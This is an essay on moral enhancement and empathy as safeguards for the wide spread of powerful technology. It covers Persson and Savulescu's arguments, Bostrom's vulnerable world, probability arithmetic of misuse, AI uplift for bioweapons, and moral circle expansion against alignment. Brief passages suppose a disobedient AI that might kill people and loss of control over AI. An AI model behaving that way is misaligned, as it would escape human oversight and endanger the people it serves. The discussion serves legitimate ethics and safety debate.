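# Moral enhancement and empathy-building as conditions for the safe spread of powerful technology

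## What is proposed, and the terms it uses

Moral enhancement is any deliberate attempt, by whatever means, to make people's motives, judgement or conduct morally better. Parents and schools already attempt it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers, scientists and religious leaders have also called for it because they think certain technologies are, or soon will be, so destructive that they can safely become widespread only if people in general become more caring, fairer and more willing to live alongside people unlike themselves. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have now raised the same worry.

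Cars show the problem on a small scale. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2011) point out that almost anyone who drives through a busy town could turn the wheel and kill several pedestrians. Suppose one driver in ten million would do this on purpose. A town with a thousand drivers will almost certainly never see it happen, but a country with fifty million should expect to have five such drivers. Countries accept this risk because one car can kill only a limited number of people.

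The proposal concerns technologies with a far higher toll. The most extreme outcome is what Persson and Savulescu call ultimate harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Malice is only one possible cause. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) lists nuclear and biological weapons, which people build in order to destroy, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance, which grow because people cannot be bothered to change their habits. The other concern is wide access, which means that very many people can use a powerful technology without special training or permission. Web search fully meets this definition, but cars fall slightly short because drivers need a licence.

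### What would have to change in people

"Empathy" is the usual word for the missing quality, but it can mean several different things. Imagine that a man is waiting for a biopsy result. His sister sits beside him, and her own stomach knots. She has emotional empathy, which means feeling what another person feels because they feel it. A salesman across the room notices that the man is frightened and judges that he would buy an expensive insurance policy today. The salesman is good at perspective-taking, which means working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily sharing it. A course that improved everyone's perspective-taking would also make him better at spotting such customers. The nurse has seen hundreds of these patients and feels no fear, but she dislikes seeing the man suffer and rings the laboratory to hurry the result. She has compassion, which is concern for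 another's suffering with a wish to relieve it, and need not involve sharing the feeling.

Acceptance of difference is the willingness to let others live by values one does not share, and to deal with them peacefully. It is distinct from empathy. A devout landlord may keep trying to make his atheist tenant pray because he feels tenderness for her. Two market traders may find each other's gods ridiculous and care nothing for each other's troubles, yet do honest business for forty years. Technology may increase the need for this acceptance. Gyngell and Easteal, in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, expect that drugs and devices for improving thought, once widely available, will make people's minds differ more, and they count this as a reason to pursue moral enhancement alongside them.

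A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests she thinks matter, and who benefits from her good motives depends on it. Societies have moral circles too. A slave trader who never cheated a neighbour had a working conscience, but his moral circle was small. Moral progress is a change in beliefs, conduct or institutions that is an improvement by moral standards, such as the abolition of slavery. It does not always require people to become better. The secret ballot reduced the bribing of voters by making it pointless, though the would-be bribers may not have become any more moral.

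The means of moral enhancement range from bedtime stories to gene editing. Moral bioenhancement is moral enhancement by drugs, brain stimulation or genetic methods, so it would include a tablet that calmed violent men but not an anger-management class with the same result. Many authors write "moral enhancement" when they mean only bioenhancement, which makes some disputes look wider than they are. John Harris, the bioethicist who has argued longest against Persson and Savulescu, credits education and public disapproval with a dramatic fall in racism over the last hundred years. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he accepts both as forms of moral enhancement. A newer means is the AI moral adviser, an AI system that informs, questions or guides a person's moral decisions. For instance, a chatbot might ask a manager whether he has heard an employee's side before he sacks her.

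Researchers who test these methods usually report an effect size, which is the difference in average score between treated and untreated groups divided by the typical spread of scores. If pupils who take a course score three points higher on a questionnaire than untrained pupils, and the typical spread is ten points, the effect size is 0.3.

### From the hydrogen bomb to the papers of 2008

The best-known early statement is *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that grew out of it, still publishes in full. According to the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, Bertrand Russell wrote the text and Albert Einstein endorsed it shortly before his death. Nine other scientists signed. The hydrogen bomb was new, and the signatories had heard on good authority that a state could now build a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one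 that destroyed Hiroshima. "We have to learn to think in a new way," Russell wrote. He meant that people should stop asking which steps would bring victory to the side they prefer, because no such steps remained, and ask which steps would prevent the war. He also blamed a failure of imagination, saying that "mankind" is a vague word and that people could hardly bring themselves to picture their own children and grandchildren dying.

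The manifesto's signatories admit that most of them are not neutral between communism and anti-communism. They ask only that nobody settle the quarrel by war, not that the two sides agree or even like each other, which is close to pure acceptance of difference. They address their closing resolution to governments. In 1955 only a handful of states held the bomb, so persuading a few governments might have been enough. It would not be enough for a technology that many people can access.

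Catholic thinkers came to a similar view in a different way. Romano Guardini, a German priest and philosopher, argued in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that modern people had gained power over nature without learning to govern that power. Pope Paul VI told the United Nations' food agency in 1970 that scientific and economic advances would come to harm humanity without social and moral progress. Pope Leo XIV has applied this thinking to AI in an encyclical.

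The academic debate dates from 2008, when the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published two papers on the subject. Persson and Savulescu started from the danger of weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, had the much more modest aim of refuting the claim that biomedical enhancement is never morally permissible. Some opponents had reached that conclusion from a common argument that a person who makes herself cleverer or stronger with drugs harms everyone else, for example by beating them to jobs. Douglas needed only one counterexample, so he looked for an enhancement that would tend to benefit other people.

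Douglas's formula is roughly that a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to give her morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. "Taken in sum" allows one motive to get worse if the whole set gets better. "Reasonably expect" means that an attempt can qualify before anyone knows how it turned out. The formula does not restrict the means, so both quiet reflection and taking a pill can qualify. It covers only motives, and Douglas does not claim that the enhanced person will always act better or that she deserves more praise.

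Douglas concedes that philosophers disagree about which motives are better, some trusting correct reasoning and others sympathy. He adds that the answer varies with the person. Love may be the right motive for a parent and the wrong one for a judge, and someone already overwhelmed by sympathy gains nothing from more of it. He therefore sets aside the good motives and targets "counter-moral emotions", his term for feelings that are plainly bad motives or that interfere with whatever the good motives turn out to be. His two examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Racial aversion can bias a person who is trying to weigh two claims fairly, and it can also suppress sympathy, so it is harmful on either view. He allows that aggression may be what is needed when one sees a stranger being attacked in the street.

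Followers of Kant might reply that motives a person engineers in herself are only as good as her reasons for engineering them. Douglas answers with the example of a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is sickened by his fellow marchers and impressed by the Jewish onlookers, and goes home with much less hatred. The man's motives have improved even though his reasons for going were vile.

Douglas finally defends a narrow case. A man called Smith can take a treatment that weakens some bad emotion. It has no side effects, Smith is free to refuse, and he chooses it for the best possible reasons. Douglas argues that this would probably be permissible, and that Smith has a moral reason to do it, just as he would if he could get the same result by working on himself. This conclusion doesn't extend to whole populations or compulsory treatment, and it doesn't establish that such a treatment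 exists. Douglas defended directly altering an emotion like racial aversion only later, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011). Harris had objected that prejudice rests largely on false beliefs and is unlikely to be a gut reaction of the kind some people have to spiders.

Douglas's way around moral disagreement has not satisfied everyone. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025), a plan for a review of the arguments about one class of drugs, still lists the lack of agreement on right and wrong among the fundamental objections. One response is to choose a more modest aim. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) counts an intervention as a moral enhancement if it makes a person more likely to consider someone else's welfare in one situation, without making her less likely to do so in another situation or towards anyone else. A drug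 that made soldiers kinder to their comrades but colder to foreigners would fail this test. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes an intervention that ensures better morality from one that merely makes people keener to be moral. The distinction matters because a person who is keen to be moral but has her facts wrong can do a great deal of damage.

### Must it come first?

People who favour moral improvement as a protection against dangerous technology can mean three things, which differ greatly in strength. The strongest is that moral improvement must come before the technology spreads, just as a state may require people to pass a test before they drive. A weaker version is that the two must advance together, as when a state lets traffic grow but expands road-safety teaching at the same rate. The weakest is that moral improvement helps whenever it occurs, just as a courtesy campaign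 for drivers does some good whenever it is run.

The prerequisite claim is that moral improvement, like a driving test, must come before wide access to powerful technology, not merely help make it safe. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese read Persson and Savulescu as saying that humanity must pursue moral enhancement first. Gordon and Ragonese themselves propose requiring moral enhancement for people who want cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs or devices that improve thinking. Harris reads Persson and Savulescu the same way and objects that the policy would delay life-saving science. Gordon and Ragonese add that it would also delay the research that moral enhancement itself needs.

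Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended waiting, and their denial is convincing as far as it goes. They want biological means of moral enhancement urgently, and only science can supply them, so stopping science would make no sense. "Why can't we have both?" they ask. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as writing elsewhere that growing powers of action "must be balanced by moral enhancement". This is the middle claim, that moral improvement must keep pace. Harris's reading has some support, though. They also speculate that technological progress has been for the worse, all things considered, ever since it first put ultimate harm within reach some decades ago, and that it will remain so for as long as people cannot handle that power responsibly. Holding that view makes it hard to be indifferent to whether moral enhancement or further technological progress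 comes first.

The weakest claim is that moral improvement would help. Almost nobody denies this in the abstract, but it commits its holder to very little, since locks, laws and vaccines also help and may do so sooner or for less money. The prerequisite claim needs much more support. Its defenders have to show that nothing else would make wide access safe enough and that people can improve in time. Even if moral improvement is necessary, it may not have to come first. A city needs a fire brigade, for example, but can build its first house without one. Douglas's 2008 paper supports none of the three claims, because it argues that moral enhancement can be permissible, which doesn't show that it would be useful against catastrophe.

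### Powerful AI, and a genius in everyone's pocket

In 2011, Persson and Savulescu listed AI, along with nanotechnology and cyberterrorism, among the things that might give millions of people the power to destroy life on Earth. AI has since become the leading concern on that list. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* that the head of the AI company Anthropic published a long warning on 26 January 2026 about the technology his company builds.

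In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots. The machines that trained it can then run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), such a country might produce biological agents and weapons systems as well as words and videos. In January, Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away but could take considerably longer.

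Amodei uses the phrase "a genius in everyone's pocket" as a warning about wide access to powerful AI. Companies rent out their AI, and when one model runs in millions of copies, there is no technical reason to restrict it to specialists. There is also a humane reason to share it, since Amodei hopes powerful AI will bring large advances in medicine and economic development and raise everyone's quality of life, which it can hardly do if few people can use it. But he argues that, until now, the people able to make a plague have mostly been trained scientists with careers to lose, while the people who would like to make one have mostly lacked the skill. Patient, expert help from an AI on every phone could give them that skill.

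Restricting powerful AI to a few people is not an obvious solution, because Amodei worries even more about governments and other established powers using it to seize control. He does not call for moral enhancement either. He doubts whether humanity's "social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" for the power they are about to receive, but those systems can mature without people becoming kinder. He proposes countering biological attacks with safeguards inside AI models, legislation, and defences such as early detection and faster vaccines.

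## Why wider access makes bad motives more dangerous

Amodei's worry about an AI genius in everyone's pocket follows reasoning that Persson and Savulescu published in 2008. They observe that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. They add that technology keeps increasing the power to harm and spreading it to more people, and that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. They conclude that humanity faces a growing risk of catastrophe unless people become morally better.

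### Harming is easier than benefiting

A driver could kill several pedestrians on any day but has probably never had the chance to save several people at once, because that requires people who are already in danger and a way to get them out of it. Persson and Savulescu base their claim on this difference in opportunity. Their 2008 paper gave the example of the student who shot 32 people dead at Virginia Tech in 2007. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the couple of minutes that the killings took.

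In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris calls it absurd to claim that killing many people is easier than saving as many. Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more than 32 pupils in as many minutes. In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board. A queue of 32 children can swallow polio vaccine on sugar lumps about as fast as the gunman fired. Harris adds that a permanent measure, such as eradicating smallpox, goes on saving lives every year.

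These cases show that a rescue can be quick, but not that the chance to make one comes up often. Schuringa could stop a bomber only because there was one on his flight, while a killer can act wherever there is a crowd. Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument in this exchange. They point out that the campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. Someone who wanted to spread the disease would need neither that reach nor the medical knowledge behind a vaccine.

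Charity is a harder case for them. They accept that most people in rich countries could fairly easily save about 1,350 lives each by giving to the most effective aid agencies, but reply that donors can do this only because the world is so unequal and because other people have already built the agencies. They say a fair comparison would include imaginary "harm agencies" that killed people just as cheaply for a fee. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the balance between harming and helping depends partly on which institutions exist.

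Persson and Savulescu have another argument that does not depend on opportunity. They compare a life to a house of cards, because a person needs countless things to go right at once, from a supply of oxygen to a working heart, and taking away any one of them kills her. A murderer therefore takes away every good year the victim had left, but a rescuer deserves only part of the credit for the good years a rescued person goes on to live.

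Harris answers that anyone who kills the owner of a doomsday machine in time saves the world as quickly as the owner would have destroyed it. Persson and Savulescu reply that a world saved one day can still end the next, and that nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will last forever. For an argument about ultimate harm, this matters more than any comparison of speeds, because defenders have to succeed every year and a single failure is enough to cause that harm.

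### A morality suited to small groups

For most of history, violent people had weapons like clubs, which could hurt only those nearby. Nuclear weapons let a few states harm people far away, and Persson and Savulescu expect newer technologies to give many more people that ability.

Savulescu and Persson doubt that people's moral instincts have kept up with technology. In *Unfit for the future* (2012), they describe humans as having spent the vast majority of about 150,000 years in small, close-knit groups, living with primitive tools and sometimes competing with other groups. They think evolution fitted moral dispositions to that life. Moral codes around the world strongly forbid killing members of one's own group, but contain fewer and weaker instructions to help anyone. Such a code works tolerably well in a village, where people can affect only their neighbours. It offers much less guidance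 on a coal plant that will affect people born on another continent in 2090. In *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017), Persson and Savulescu expect common-sense morality to become much more demanding if people revise it to suit present conditions.

The evolutionary claim is a hypothesis, as its proponents acknowledge, and half of their case does not depend on it. Even a few murderous people would be dangerous with terrible weapons, whatever made them murderous. The hypothesis matters more for explaining why decent people who would never hurt a neighbour ignore distant harms that they help to cause.

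### The arithmetic of access

Suppose that N people have access to a technology with which any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and that each of them misuses it in a given year with probability p. The chance that one particular person does not misuse it is 1 − p. If the N people act independently, the chance that none of them misuses it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

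1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person with access to a technology has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it each year. If a thousand specialists have access, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1%. If a million people have access, it is about 63%, although nobody has become any worse. A moral improvement that halved each person's chance would lower the yearly risk to 39%. Lowering it to 1% would require a hundredfold improvement, to about one in 100 million per person, and a 1% yearly risk still adds up to about 63% over a century.

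The benefit of halving p depends heavily on how large the danger was to begin with. The table assumes that a million people have access.

| Each person's yearly chance of misuse | Yearly chance of catastrophe | The same after p halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows the value of p for any such technology, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. Halving misuse almost halves the risk of disaster when misuse is very rare, but barely reduces the risk in any one year when misuse is common enough to make disaster nearly certain. Moral improvement would therefore reduce the risk least in the situations where people would most want it to.

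Persson and Savulescu made this point in 2008 without a formula. They wrote that even if only a tiny fraction of people want to cause mass death, a huge population is bound to contain some of them "unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced". They considered two alternatives, a drastically smaller population and mass genetic screening, but dismissed both because they saw no morally acceptable way to make either effective enough. They did not list limiting the number of people with access, although in the formula cutting N to a hundredth helps as much as cutting p to a hundredth.

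### A few extreme people, or the habits of billions

The same average risk can be concentrated in a few people. Suppose 999,900 of the million people would never misuse the technology and each of the other hundred has a 1% chance of doing so this year. The average chance is still one in a million, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is still about 63%. A course that made the 999,900 twice as kind would not change that figure, unless their kindness made the other hundred less likely to misuse the technology.

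In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expects that hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of ideological hatred, for revenge, to extort money, because of a delusion, or just to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

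Bostrom thinks changing people's preferences would do little to protect against this kind of danger. He estimates that halving the number of people who would use a technology for mass destruction would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. One person might be able to kill a million people with it, or a hundred million, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to wreck civilisation could be one, or dozens, or thousands. He treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely.

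Suppose the residual is 8,000 would-be attackers and moral improvement cuts it to 4,000. That saves civilisation only if the number of attackers needed to destroy it is between 4,000 and 8,000. If it takes ten, or five hundred, enough would remain. On Bostrom's assumption, that range accounts for only about 8% of the cases in which 8,000 attackers would have been enough.

Bostrom concludes that changing preferences could usefully supplement other measures but would give very partial protection, unless someone re-engineered human nature across the whole world. He is more hopeful about the first few years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it and employers can screen them. He is also more hopeful when the danger comes from a few powerful states, since a nuclear standoff would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland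 and Sweden do. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the residual by deradicalising people drawn to totalitarian movements, which is a much narrower project than making humanity kinder but is at least aimed at the people who pose the threat.

Persson and Savulescu also worry about a danger that doesn't depend on extremists. *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* covers both deliberate misuse, such as biological or nuclear terrorism, and global collective action problems, such as climate change and the inequality between rich and poor countries. In a collective action problem, each person does what suits her and the combined result is bad for everyone. Bostrom remarks that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive a car did so. A moral enhancement programme could therefore do good by slightly improving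 most people's motives, even if it never reached any terrorists.

Bostrom doubts that a modest increase in altruism would make people much safer. He imagines a technology that saves each user some share of her yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world uses it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2% to tempt them, the change would protect them only from technologies that offer between 1% and 2%. His example depends on an all-or-nothing threshold, though. Climate damage mostly increases with emissions, so a modest change in what people are willing to give up would still prevent some of it.

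A programme of moral improvement could do real good against climate change but almost none against terrorism or the misuse of AI to kill on a large scale.

### How AI could separate skill from restraint

In the examples so far, p stayed the same while N grew. Amodei's point about trained scientists and would-be killers implies that powerful AI could raise both. The long training that a biological weapon now requires keeps N small by limiting how many people are capable of making one, and it tends to keep p low by keeping out those who would want to use the skill for murder. AI that made the training unnecessary would remove both barriers and, in Amodei's words, "break the correlation between ability and motive".

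A hypothetical example shows how much the risk could grow when more people gain a dangerous skill and the average chance of misuse also rises. If ten thousand experts each have a one in 100 million chance of misusing the skill in a given year, their combined yearly risk is about 0.01%. If ten million members of the public gain the same skill, with an average yearly chance of one in a million, about ten of them will misuse it each year. The expected number of attacks rises a hundred-thousandfold, although the number of capable people rises only a thousandfold.

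The need for training has never stopped everyone with bad motives, as Amodei knows. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician, and the FBI took nearly twenty years to catch him. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, worked in biodefence. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they could not make or obtain one. This explanation fits Aum Shinrikyo well. Bostrom notes that the cult, like al-Qaeda, tried to get biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them.

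### Does access to AI give people the ability?

All this assumes that AI models let people do things they could not do before. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Before the split, everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs. Nobody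 taught either group any laboratory technique beyond safety, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the AI users (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. There were some signs that AI helped a little. It seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though that gap could also be chance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence in their assistants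 fell over the weeks.

This is somewhat reassuring about the models of 2025, but the trial was too small to settle much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's estimate is consistent with a doubling but probably not a tripling, if the two figures measure the same thing.

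The 5% figure is also not a person's chance of making a weapon, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps as separate exercises. An attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and join the steps together. However, AI companies have since released more capable models, and people are getting more practice in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also measured only ability, not how many people would want to do harm.

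### Would they try?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that few of the people who gained the ability to carry out a biological attack might use it. Such an attack could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and lacks the military glamour that attracts many violent men. It might also take months of careful work, and most disturbed loners may not have the patience, even with an AI to guide them.

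He calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none. Terrorists with a cause are often patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Even a very rare motive has to appear only once. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't come immediately after many people gain the ability to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years.

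The chance that any one person with access to a powerful technology would use it for an attack in a given year is probably small. But if a million people have access, that chance has to be about one in 100 million before the yearly risk of an attack falls to 1%. The scarcity of past attacks cannot establish a figure that low, because almost everyone with the motive has so far lacked the means. Cars are a better guide because nearly every adult can get one, and a very small number of drivers do deliberately drive into crowds.

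The formula also assumes that people act independently, and they may not. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would misuse the technology, and that in the tenth, during a wave of fanaticism, each person's chance of misusing it rises to one in 100,000. The long-run average is still one in a million, but the average yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 63% to about 10%, because the attacks are concentrated in the bad years. The chance over a decade is still about 65%. Imitation, however, raises the risk. After a first attack everyone would know that such a thing was possible, and Bostrom thinks this would make others more likely to try. Broad moral improvement could also help in a way the formula leaves out, since a calmer and more tolerant society might have fewer bad years.

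### Science as a defence

Harris's main objection is that science produces protection as well as weapons. If someone engineered a deadlier smallpox, faster science might produce a vaccine in time. Science might also deal with asteroids and natural epidemics, which better human motives would not prevent. The ethicist Elizabeth Fenton argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that dramatic moral enhancement may also depend on the scientific progress that Persson and Savulescu fear.

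Persson and Savulescu accept that point, and they see almost no chance of undoing the destructive power that people already have. The remaining dispute is over whether defences will arrive in time. Amodei expects them to lag in biology, because a disease spreads on its own while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks and thinks defenders might keep up if they invest enough. Science may therefore make wide access safer for some technologies but not for others.

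Harris also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. An incompetent person could cause a disaster without meaning any harm, and better motives would not prevent it. Persson and Savulescu reply that they called moral enhancement necessary for removing the danger, never sufficient. That answers the charge that they overlooked incompetence, but it makes their proposal more demanding, because humanity would need something else in addition to moral enhancement.

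Harris argues that reducing malevolence may not be enough if a single malevolent person can cause disaster. Persson and Savulescu wrote that eliminating the risk would take a moral enhancement that "extends to all of us", yet they claimed only that it could reduce malevolence. In the example of a million users, a treatment that reached everyone on Earth and halved the chance of misuse would still leave a 39% risk of catastrophe every year.

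## How wider empathy and tolerance are meant to make AI go well

Writers on AI expect better motives to do more than reduce the number of murderous users. Some hope that engineers and executives who cared more about the people affected would build better systems. Others want humanity to start caring about animals and digital minds before anyone permanently sets the values of a very powerful AI. Still others think that more tolerant countries and companies would be less likely to race or fight one another. These hopes depend on different people changing in different ways. A month in a mining village might change an engineer's priorities without affecting any terrorists, and two governments could agree to stop racing without either coming to care about animals.

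### Fewer people who would misuse AI

Persson and Savulescu's argument is mainly about the people who use powerful technology. Its weakness is that voluntary training in compassion would rarely reach those who plan mass killings, because they are unlikely to sign up.

Cheaper computing could extend the problem from people who use AI to people who build it. Brian Tomasik, a writer mainly concerned with reducing suffering, discusses this in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. Drawing on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he warns that faster hardware would make general AI cheaper to create and might let more extreme groups join the race to build it. A group that trained its own system could leave out all the safeguards that large companies put in theirs.

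### Engineers and leaders who care about the people affected

Far fewer people build AI than use it, so changing the builders looks more manageable than changing the users. Kailash Satyarthi, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, proposed a way to do this in a newspaper column in July 2026, shortly after addressing the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. He would send AI engineers and developers out of their laboratories for one month to meet children who work in mines and factories, families who have fled conflict, and communities living with poverty and discrimination.

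Satyarthi thinks many of AI's failures, including bias and exclusion, happen because designers overlooked somebody. He calls for stronger regulation, but argues that laws only set limits, ethics only defines what is right, and neither changes designers' mindset. He wants compassion to change it. He distinguishes compassion from empathy, yet says compassion begins with recognising another person's suffering as one's own. That is closer to emotional empathy than to the compassion of the nurse who hurried a biopsy result without sharing her patient's fear.

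The proposal is most plausible as a way to correct honest oversights. An engineer who has stayed with a family of six that shares one phone may notice that her app assumes every user has a private one. But she could have learned the same thing from a good survey, without becoming more empathetic. Satyarthi cites no trial in which such a month changed what engineers went on to build. He also acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that companies and countries are competing for power and the competition rewards speed. An engineer who comes home wanting to delay a product would still face her manager's launch deadline.

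Executives and politicians have more freedom to act on their motives, but that creates the risk of a morality set by a few. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, raises this concern. If a hundred people at one company decide how an AI will answer questions about abortion, blasphemy or eating meat, their compassion may improve the answers, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in them.

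Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, has a more basic doubt, which applies to kind people as much as to cruel ones. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) he sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. AI systems that sincerely served people might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. The systems might also produce temptations that hardly anyone can resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

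A mayor may have been honest for twenty years while auditors checked her budget. Nobody, perhaps not even the mayor, knows what she would do with an AI that could read every resident's messages and predict who will vote against her. If Dai is right, good character under present conditions is only weak evidence that someone would behave well after a large jump in power, even if a training programme has improved that character. Dai looks to AI for much of the remedy. *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (2018) argues that designers should not assume that humans are safe, and should look for ways AI could support people's moral reflection.

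### Whose interests the AI takes into account

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend, which would not protect beings whose suffering the designers ignore. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, therefore tentatively puts widening humanity's moral circle ahead of alignment. Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral circles grow.

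Anthis starts from the possibility that civilisation will last for a very long time and spread to other stars, making the number of beings able to suffer enormous. Many of them might be hard to sympathise with, such as a sophisticated program that mines asteroids and has no face or voice. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and Anthis expects this to continue, for labour, experiments or entertainment. The weaker beings' suffering might even be useful to those in charge, if punishment turns out to motivate a digital workforce better than reward.

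He puts the chance that the moral circle will never include all sentient beings at roughly 5% to 30%, and says he cannot justify the figure. A future with that much neglected suffering might be very bad, so he estimates the expected value of humanity's long-term future as close to zero. On that view, most people in his field overestimate how much good it does to prevent extinction and underestimate how much good it does to improve whatever future there is.

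Anthis sees two reasons to start widening moral circles now. Designers may fix an AI's values in a way that later generations cannot change, which he calls value lock-in. Humanity might also send out colonising ships that travel too fast for later moral changes to reach them. People also have a selfish reason to fund alignment, since a disobedient AI might kill them, but no such reason to protect a digital miner. When he wrote, he knew of only one organisation, his own, that was explicitly trying to widen moral circles for the sake of the far future. Several were working on alignment, with combined budgets of about $6.6 million in 2016.

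He also guesses that technical research is generally easier than changing society, and concedes that this is the strongest argument for putting alignment first.

In his reply to Anthis's *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, Gregory Lewis argues that a wide moral circle may be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for AI to go well. Designers who care nothing for animals could still build an AI that learns values well enough to avoid their mistakes. Designers who love animals could also be selfish or unreflective in other ways, or lose control of the AI through an arms race or a technical error. Lewis agrees that less prejudice against other species would be better, all else being equal. But he says that giving this the same priority as AI alignment would require believing in an "AI immaculate conception", in which only designers without moral flaws can produce an AI that makes no serious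 moral mistakes.

Much then depends on how the AI gets its values. Under one proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. If such reflection reliably led to concern for all sentient beings, nobody would need to campaign for that concern in advance. Anthis doubts that it would, because he thinks the conclusion depends heavily on the values people start from. Another commenter replied that developers should then treat a result that excludes some sentient beings as a serious bug and repair the process. But if developers keep adjusting the process until it gives the answer they want, they are making the decision themselves and the reflection adds little.

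The case for widening the public's moral circle is stronger if an AI serves the preferences people already have. A later commenter reads Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) as describing such a design, in which an AI would value animals' interests only as far as humans care about them. If most people cared a little more about pigs, the AI would protect pigs a little more. *Moral alignment*, an essay on the same forum, suggests that developers aim directly at the good of all beings. Its writer had assumed that an AI serving human flourishing would necessarily serve the rest of life as well, but no longer thinks developers should rely on that. The direct approach would require persuading far fewer people, but it would also let a few people decide the AI's morality.

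All these designs depend on alignment, because the makers' kindness won't shape an AI's behavior if the AI doesn't do what they want. Anthis points out that alignment may turn out to be easy, for instance if AI develops slowly enough for engineers to correct faults as they appear. In that case, the size of the moral circle would matter a great deal. But this is a stronger argument for working on both problems than for working on the moral circle first.

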